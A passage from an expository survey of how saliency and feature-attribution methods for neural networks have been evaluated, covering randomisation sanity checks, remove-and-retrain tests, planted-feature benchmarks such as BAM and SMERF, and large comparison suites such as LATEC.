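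That criticism doesn't fit integrated gradients or SHAP well, because their theorems are correct and are about attribution. It's also hard to blame axioms for many of the methods. Half of the ten in the earlier table came out before the two theorems, and the later class activation maps relied mostly on localisation, metrics and pictures.

### No agreed purpose

Researchers have to know what explanations are for before they can compare them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers on interpretability had a variety of aims, including trust, finding causes, coping with new situations, informing human decisions and checking fairness. He also observed that these aims were hard to score because the usual measures of a model use only its predictions and the correct answers, and people who also ask for an explanation usually want something those measures leave out.

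One of his examples is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that had protected them. Yet predicting a lower risk for them would have improved the model's score on a test of accuracy on similar data.

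Doshi-Velez and Kim made much the same diagnosis, writing that researchers largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They also wrote that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a model. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large biological dataset may have hours to study one.

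They did not conclude that comparison was hopeless. They sorted evaluations into three kinds:

- Experts use explanations in their real work, for example to diagnose patients.
- Ordinary people do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation.
- A formula scores the explanations without any people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or the measure involved.

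They also proposed a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would record how well the method helped with the task. Researchers could then look for groups of tasks that need similar explanations. They proposed getting the data from shared collections of problems, with experts on hand to judge the results, and expected filling the table to be expensive.

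The proposal is a good reply to anyone who uses the variety of purposes as an excuse for not comparing methods. If doctors and scientists need different things from an explanation, researchers should run several comparisons. Most of the purposes on Lipton's list also require at least that an explanation depend on the model being explained. An auditor checking for discrimination and an engineer looking for a bug both need this, and researchers could have tested for it without settling what else makes an explanation good.

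### Why there was no common task

Other parts of machine learning had disagreements too, but still measured which methods worked better. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs assessed American research on machine translation and found many impressive theories but few working translations. Funding collapsed for decades. When the US defence research agency DARPA backed the field again in the late 1980s, it adopted an arrangement that the linguist Mark Liberman later called the common task framework. Competitors get a public set of training data with answers and try to predict those answers, and a referee runs each entry on hidden test data and reports a single score. The US standards agency NIST prepared the hidden data and acted as referee. Liberman observed that under this arrangement error rates tend to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements.

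The statistician David Donoho, who credits the framework with much of machine learning's success, describes a newer version in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that combines shared data, shared code and challenge problems. When researchers have all three, they can quickly build on each other's work, and performance on the chosen measure climbs. The most common incomplete combination is data and code without a challenge. Attribution research looks like an example. Its researchers could use the same photographs and downloadable networks, and often each other's code, but they had no defined task.

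Researchers had no correct answers to compare methods against, because the labels on photographs don't record what a network relied on. Even for a model as fully known as the loan formula, anyone comparing methods would first have to define a correct score, and that definition would favour some methods over others.

Keeping test data secret seems to have mattered less than agreeing on a score. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that statisticians recommended locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and their benchmarks still worked.

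The lack of a common task left the field with few comparisons, but the wrong common task might have done more harm. The ImageNet localisation contest that Simonyan and colleagues entered offered data, competitors and a score. If attribution researchers had spent the following years competing on it, they would probably have produced maps that outlined objects very well but were not necessarily faithful to the model.

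Without a challenge, consensus had to come from what *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls "organic" evaluation, the traditional system of peer review and citation in which scientists weigh several values and gradually come to agree. Most sciences have worked this way, so it isn't a defect in itself. But it depends on researchers running and publishing comparisons, so it matters whether they are rewarded for doing so.

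### Pruning and metric learning

Neural network pruning is a good test of whether the lack of ground truth fully explains why interpretability research produced few comparisons. Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller or faster, ideally without making it less accurate. Anyone can measure both size and accuracy, so if the lack of ground truth were the full explanation, pruning research should have done better at comparing methods.

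Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, gathered results from 81 papers, all but two of them published since 2010. They wanted to know which pruning method was best but could not tell from the published results. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Dozens of the methods never appeared in a later paper's comparisons. The papers used 195 combinations of 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models can classify with over 99% accuracy.

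Because of this isolation, some authors also reinvented methods from the 1980s and 1990s. One widely used rule, which removes the parameters with the smallest values, dates from 1989 and reappeared in 2015. The figures may understate the problem, because Blalock and colleagues found some of their papers by following comparisons from one paper to the next, which would tend to miss papers that nobody compared with anything.

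*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock and colleagues, 2020) argued that pruning methods were hard to compare because experiments were not standardized, and introduced a software library called ShrinkBench to help. *ThinResNet* (2023) reports that many papers now use it. But *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers still had to work out what a fair comparison was. After pruning, researchers usually train the network a little more to recover its accuracy, and a larger learning rate in this step can improve the result considerably. If two papers use different rates, the difference between their results may not be due to the pruning methods alone.

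Metric learning already had standard datasets. Researchers train a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, which is useful for image search and face recognition. They compete mostly over the loss, the formula that measures the network's error during training. Papers reported large and steady gains on three standard datasets: birds (CUB200), cars (Cars196) and products for sale online (SOP). Many claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

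*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reran 13 losses, plus one combined with a technique for selecting training examples. All used the same network and image processing. Each loss got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data separate from the test set, followed by ten training runs with the best settings. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

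| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

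On this measure, the 2006 contrastive loss scored highest of all 14 entries on birds. The best newer losses beat it by about four points on cars and three on products, which is real progress but far less than a doubling. FastAP did worse than the contrastive loss on all three datasets, though it improved a good deal on birds when Musgrave and colleagues trained it with larger batches of images.

The field got this so wrong despite having shared data partly because papers used the same datasets but different experimental setups. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network already scored 48.7% on birds, against 41.1% for the competitors' network. Most papers also had no separate data for tuning. They checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value, which inflates the result.

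The old methods also got unfairly low scores. Some of these seem to come from a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as images in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Later papers copied the low numbers into their tables without rerunning the method. One standard measure was also close to meaningless, since a network with random weights scored 81.2 out of 100 on the products dataset.

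Pruning researchers neglected comparisons even though they had an objective score, so the lack of ground truth is not enough to explain the shortage of comparisons in attribution. The metric learning results suggest that a shared dataset may not fix the problem either. Both studies measured what researchers did, which makes their evidence much firmer than anything in the debate about reviewers, but neither tested whether reviewers preferred new methods. Blalock and colleagues attribute the missing comparisons in pruning mainly to a lack of standards, which makes comparing difficult even for people who want to do it.

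### The case for variety

Some people think the imbalance did little harm, or even some good. Lipton and Steinhardt recorded several objections to their own demand for rigour. Early readers of their paper compared research to a training algorithm that takes fast, noisy steps and finishes sooner than one that calculates each step carefully. The 2012 paper behind the ImageNet breakthrough introduced several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. Delaying the paper for those tests would probably not have been worth it. Strict standards can also slow down unusual ideas, and the person who invents a method need not be the one who evaluates it.

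Lipton and Steinhardt accepted these points but replied that many of the checks they wanted take only a few extra days. The argument about specialists also assumes that enough people do evaluations, but few did in explanation research up to 2020.

A more radical objection is that benchmarks themselves do damage. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They argue that this focus brought great achievements but held back work on long-standing problems, including explainability. According to the summary of their case in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several older approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy, which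 deep learning can reliably raise by using larger models. If researchers can publish well only by setting a record, their safest plan is to slightly improve something that already works.

This is better evidence about incentives than the rest of the debate offers, though it concerns AI research as a whole. The older approaches may also have lost ground simply because deep learning did the tasks better. *Position* (2026) adds that benchmark results can be unreliable, because the winning method often depends on the choice of test set and random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain.

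Attribution research did benefit somewhat from having no single benchmark. Game theory, layer-by-layer relevance and local linear models are quite different ideas, and the field might have dropped some of them early if it had settled on one score in 2013. Researchers who found flaws in saliency methods designed better ones, and others then found flaws in those. Leavitt and Morcos saw value in this cycle, which can look wasteful from outside, and regarded it as normal iteration and replication.

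The argument is much less convincing for the many class activation maps. Most of them change how Grad-CAM weights its grids, the kind of small, safe improvement that Koch and Peterson expect benchmarks to encourage. The field developed these methods without a benchmark, so it had much of the narrowness they expect from benchmarks but no scores to show which changes helped.

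## What did the first critical tests of saliency maps find?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found several ways to test attribution methods without knowing the correct attribution for a natural photograph. They scrambled networks to see whether the maps changed, deleted the pixels with the highest scores, and trained networks on altered images in which only certain features could matter. Some popular methods did badly, but critics soon found flaws in the tests too.

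### Scrambling the network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If someone replaces them with random numbers and a saliency map stays the same, the map can't explain what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the map of an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
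3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until every weight is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They ran the test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another version, they scrambled a single layer and left the rest intact.

They also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

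Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. The maps from these two failing methods hardly changed on any of the networks, even when all the weights were random.

The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer and a 3-by-3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLU units are active. This pattern of active units stays the same across an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too. The map therefore shows outlines even when the weights are random.

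Whether integrated gradients passed depended on whether the sign of the scores counted, because the method multiplies by the input. In a linear model with a black reference input, each pixel's score is its value times its weight. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 8, and the trained weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The scores are 0, 0, 5 and −8. If the random weights are −1, 1, 1 and 1, the scores become 0, 0, 5 and 8. The last score has changed sign, but a map of absolute values would look the same. Similarly, in Inception v3, the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a bird remained recognisable in the maps of absolute values after several more stages.

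Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images could have caused the failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond mainly to it. A trained network should also respond to the digit, because it determines the label. The two networks' saliency maps could then look alike even if the attribution method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs have one centred object, so they may have the same problem.

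Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

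These results show that guided backpropagation does respond to training in some tasks. But the evidence is mainly example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, a practice the original paper had warned against. They also agreed with the original paper's premise that a method whose maps don't depend on the model is useless for explaining or debugging it. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a guided backpropagation map still couldn't show whether the network had learned anything. Theory supported this too, since Nie and colleagues had found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

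Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the use of the test to rank methods. Their first argument was that noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of how alike two maps look, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so they count as very different, which is the desired result. Gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy, and some of their success on the test may come from this noise.

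The other argument was that a network with random top layers is still partly the same network. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after the top layers are randomized. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and its contribution to the next unit is positive under random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching that contribution. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

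They also ran a different test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on this test, and several versions of LRP also did well. Some of the researchers had helped invent LRP, which does poorly on the scrambling test, so they had a stake in the argument. The researchers acknowledged that the blurring test was imperfect because it also relies on altered images.

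The test can still serve as a pass-or-fail check. If a method's maps don't change at all when the weights become random, the method shouldn't be used to explain what a network learned. Binder and colleagues, who criticized the test, accepted this. But a larger change doesn't make a method better. Recent papers mostly use the test in this limited way. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats them as a complementary diagnostic, and reports similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 between one new LRP variant's maps before and after scrambling. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

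The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of image patches before and after overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text. Integrated gradients, which had mixed results in 2018, did well on a weather model in *GNN-VIEW* (2026). That study also compared each map with the input itself, which is a useful check because integrated gradients multiplies by the input.

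### Removing the important pixels

Pixel flipping, an older and more direct test, works like the deletion test described earlier. The tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value, and a large fall in accuracy or confidence counts in the method's favour. But the network was not trained on photographs with pixels blanked out, a weakness that had already made Sundararajan and colleagues wary of such tests.

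In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how serious this weakness is. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in the test photographs cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information the task required, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

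Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network after each deletion. They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. For each setting, they trained five new networks from scratch to even out random variation. If accuracy fell sharply, the method had found pixels the new network needed.

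The first check of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

The main experiment covered 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector. The table shows accuracy in percent after they removed 90% of the pixels, so lower is better.

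| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

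Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% after 90% of the pixels were removed according to its scores, almost the same as on intact photographs. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, did far better than random. With retraining, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on two of the three datasets, which weakens the evidence for it from the blurring test.

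The poor results came partly from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative score counted as one of the least important. When they squared the scores, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. "Worse than random" therefore describes only the signed rankings. Squaring alone can't explain the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, though, because they still did far better than the squared basic methods.

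The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network differs from the one the maps explain. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, pointed out that the two networks might use different features and be equally accurate. Suppose loan applicants always submit either two proofs of income or none, and the bank's model uses only the first. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to the first proof. If a tester deletes that proof and retrains, the new model uses the second and does just as well, so ROAR counts the accurate attribution as a failure.

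Hooker and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and that accuracy would drop suddenly once the last of any redundant features was removed. This is reasonable when accuracy falls a lot, but much less convincing when it holds up, because photographs contain many redundant pixels, as the 63.53% result shows. ROAR seems to be a better measure of how much information about the label remains in the image than of what a particular network used.

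The success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared has a simpler possible explanation. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a network can fill in many small holes but not one large one. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this on bird photographs without using any attribution method. After they removed a random 90% of the pixels, a retrained network was still 61.95% accurate. Accuracy was only 5.33% when they instead removed a single random rectangle of the same total area, which is even lower than VarGrad's result on Birdsnap, although the datasets and training differed.

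Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across three datasets and three levels of removal, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winners tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels. The winners may also identify important pixels better, but ROAR can't separate that from the effect of smoothness.

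*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and confirmed the weak results of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not tested, did well, but its maps are very smooth. The researchers' own method matched Grad-CAM only after they smoothed its maps.

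ROAD, a later version of ROAR by Rong and colleagues, avoids retraining and, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), needs 99% less computation. Rong and colleagues had found that the ranking of methods under ROAR could change depending on whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. ROAD is also designed to keep the shape of the removed area from revealing the label, but smooth maps still tend to score better. Blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

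### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid both deletion and scrambling if they control what a network learns. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 10 kinds of object, 10 kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

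Yang and Kim checked that the object network relied on the objects and the scene network did not. On images without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give a dog much more importance in the object network than in the scene network. BAM tests for this difference, so it doesn't require knowing the dog's correct score in either network.

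Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks, while guided backpropagation changed little and still outlined the dog. TCAV, a method that scores whole concepts instead of pixels, did slightly better than Grad-CAM, but Been Kim had helped invent both TCAV and BAM. Yang and Kim also altered pasted dogs until adding one to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the dog's region a much higher score in over 80% of the images, but gradients and Grad-CAM did not.

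Zhou and colleagues criticised another part of BAM, in which the pasted dog helped to identify the scene. They argued that a network could ignore the dog and use only the scenery, so one could not assume that the dog deserved a high score. Yang and Kim's checks partly answer this objection. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests in the training images, accuracy on bamboo forests was 97% with the dog and 78% without it. When dogs appeared in every kind of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%. The first network evidently used the dog, but it could also recognise most of the forests without it.

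To rule out such alternatives, Zhou and colleagues broke the original link between images and labels. They took photographs of easily confused bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5, it can only guess. They then chose one of the new labels and altered every image that had it, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or changing its brightness. Any network that still classified well had to be using the altered region.

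They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the region, whatever its size. None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed 40%.

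The tester also has to define the relevant region correctly. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of each image and the other has one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top, so a map that highlights the empty top edge may be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted both places as relevant, and noted that earlier tests had often missed this possibility.

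In all these tests, the network needed to look at only one thing. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test saliency methods on networks that combine several clues. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that may contain a white letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the answer is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, if the large box is present, the network must check for the small box; otherwise, it must read the letter. Kim and colleagues trained a network for each of seven rules and confirmed on new images of every type that it followed the rule almost perfectly.

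A method succeeded on an image type if it put more than half of its total attribution on the relevant objects. Under the two simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, but gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Under the five complex rules, only one version of LRP succeeded on every image type, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted practically every object in the image, so nobody could have worked out the rule from its maps. The methods also did worse when the image contained more objects, even if the extra ones were irrelevant.

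### Do planted results carry over to natural images?

Yang and Kim said that a method that did well on BAM might still be wrong about natural photographs. They argued that failures should carry over better, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Kim and colleagues tested part of this argument by replacing SMERF's black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method's worst results were then far below the threshold for success, even under the simple rules. They concluded that results on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit on what to expect in more realistic images.

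The rankings carry over less well, even from one planted test to another. Plain gradients were among the best methods in two of BAM's three measurements and among the worst in SMERF. SMERF's black backgrounds may be partly responsible. With a black reference input, integrated gradients multiply the gradient at every black pixel by zero, so they can't attribute anything to the background, while plain gradients can. This would give integrated gradients an advantage in SMERF that they wouldn't have in a photograph.

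Guided backpropagation has the most consistently poor record. It did badly in the scrambling test, ROAR, BAM and SMERF, and did well only on the special tasks of Yona and Greenfeld and the blurring test of Binder and colleagues. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test and did well on BAM, but it did much worse on SMERF's complex rules than on the simple ones, and Zhou and colleagues found that it often missed the features they had planted. The stadium experiment makes good results on natural photographs seem even less likely, but its networks were still following rules about boxes and letters, while a network trained on ordinary photographs may use features that nobody thought to plant.

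## Why did larger benchmarks not settle which attribution method is best?

Most early critics judged a handful of methods with one or two tests of their own design. Running many methods through many tests was the obvious remedy, but it could still go wrong, as the loan example shows. The bank's formula is g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are proofs of income and x₃ is an old bank account. An applicant who has all three gets a score of 1.3. Gradient and occlusion assign the three features attributions of (0, 0, 0.3), while integrated gradients and Shapley values assign (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

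One common faithfulness metric deletes each feature separately and correlates the drops in output with the attribution scores. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) calls it Faithfulness Estimate. Deleting either proof of income alone changes nothing, and deleting the account lowers the output by 0.3, so the drops are (0, 0, 0.3). Gradient and occlusion scores match these drops and get a correlation of +1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values get −1, the worst possible result.

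The deletion metric described earlier instead removes features in ranked order. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) computes it by averaging the model's outputs as features are removed, so a low score is better.

| Scores from | Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, occlusion | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
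| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.6 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values now rank first. The ranking can also reverse within a single metric. Sensitivity-n, which Gevaert and colleagues also tested, deletes n features at a time and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the deleted features' scores. With n = 1, this is the correlation above. With n = 2, deleting both proofs lowers the output by 1.0, and deleting one proof and the account lowers it by 0.3. Integrated gradients gives summed scores of 1.0 for the two proofs and 0.8 for each mixed pair, so its correlation is +1. The gradient gives 0 and 0.3, so its correlation is −1.

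### What the shared suites fixed

In the early 2020s, several groups built shared suites for testing explanations. Each standardised a different part of the work:

- Quantus is a software library of metrics. It gives researchers common code for testing faithfulness, robustness (whether a map stays stable when the input changes slightly), complexity (whether a map is concise) and sensitivity to randomisation.
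- OpenXAI fixed datasets, trained models and metrics, mostly for tables of data such as credit records, and published leaderboards.
- CLEVR-XAI uses computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, with questions about them. The question determines which objects a network should need, and those objects serve as the ground truth.
- FunnyBirds uses computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Testers can remove a part without leaving a hole in the picture.

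Shared code prevents two groups from getting different results because they programmed the same metric differently. It doesn't establish whether +1 or −1 is the right result for the loan example, since both come from correct code. CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds come closer to providing a ground truth, but they use artificial pictures, and the planted tests described earlier gave little reason to expect rankings on such pictures to hold for photographs.

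### LATEC's 7,560 combinations

In 2024, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, introduced LATEC, a much broader comparison. The paper first reviewed 18 earlier studies of saliency methods for images. A typical study had tested about five methods, and only two of the 18 had used more than three metrics. The studies contradicted each other on Grad-CAM, which did well in some set-ups and badly in others.

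LATEC tested 17 methods with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. It used three datasets each of ordinary images, volumes (such as three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds (objects represented as points in space). Each dataset was tested with three networks. Some methods work only on certain networks or data, which left 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric.

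Klein and colleagues took the median score for each dataset and network, averaged these medians, and ranked the methods separately on each metric. The table shows each method's mean rank across the 11 faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best. They ranked 17 methods for images and volumes and 14 for point clouds.

| Method | Images | Best and worst rank on images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
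| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 1, 12 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 1, 11 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 1, 17 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3, 12 | 12.8 | – |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 6, 15 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8, 17 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 9, 17 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs taken from the training data, and DeepLIFT SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. Kernel SHAP uses a LIME-style regression weighted to return Shapley values. All three approximate Shapley values, but on images Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP lead the table while Kernel SHAP is near the bottom. A uniqueness theorem for Shapley values is therefore a poor guide to how a practical approximation will score. Kernel SHAP was also at a disadvantage on images because it scored patches of pixels, and its results depended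 heavily on how the image was divided.

In LATEC, guided backpropagation ranks above Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which both passed the scrambling test that it failed. LATEC did not include a randomisation metric, so a method could rank well even if its maps barely depended on the trained weights. Guided backpropagation's lead over Grad-CAM is too small to mean much. It came first on two metrics, including Faithfulness Estimate, and last on ROAD, the later version of ROAR.

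Such disagreement was common. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks on the different faithfulness metrics were less scattered than random ranks. On images, they were less scattered in 44% of cases on average. The figure was 100% for Expected Gradients, 22% for guided backpropagation and 0% for occlusion. A researcher who uses only one or two metrics can easily pick ones that favour a particular method, even by accident.

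Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it did well on both faithfulness and robustness. On images, its mean robustness rank of 4.2 was the best of any method. The advice is reasonable for images, but on point clouds seven of the 14 methods had a better mean rank for faithfulness. LIME's rank changed even more, from last on images to first on point clouds. Expected Gradients came last on all three complexity metrics for images, but Klein and colleagues distrust those metrics, which treat each pixel separately and so penalise maps that highlight one compact region.

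LATEC also did not reproduce ROAR's most striking result, a substantial gain in faithfulness from combining the maps of many noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad and VarGrad do. This fits the later finding that ROAR tends to favour smooth maps.

Averaging over 11 metrics reduces the influence of any unusual one, but it also gives the most weight to whichever kind of metric is most numerous. Six of the 11 remove or restore pixels or regions in ranked order. In the loan example, a benchmark with six such metrics and one single-feature correlation would rank integrated gradients above occlusion, and the opposite mixture would reverse that ranking. Klein and colleagues chose standard metrics from widely used libraries, which guards against cherry-picking, but a metric's popularity doesn't determine how much weight it deserves.

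### Useless maps with good scores

A mean rank also can't show whether the top-ranked method is any good. Stassin and colleagues tested this by adding three fake methods to nine real ones: random noise, an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of every image. None of the fake methods uses the network, so a faithfulness metric should rank all three last.

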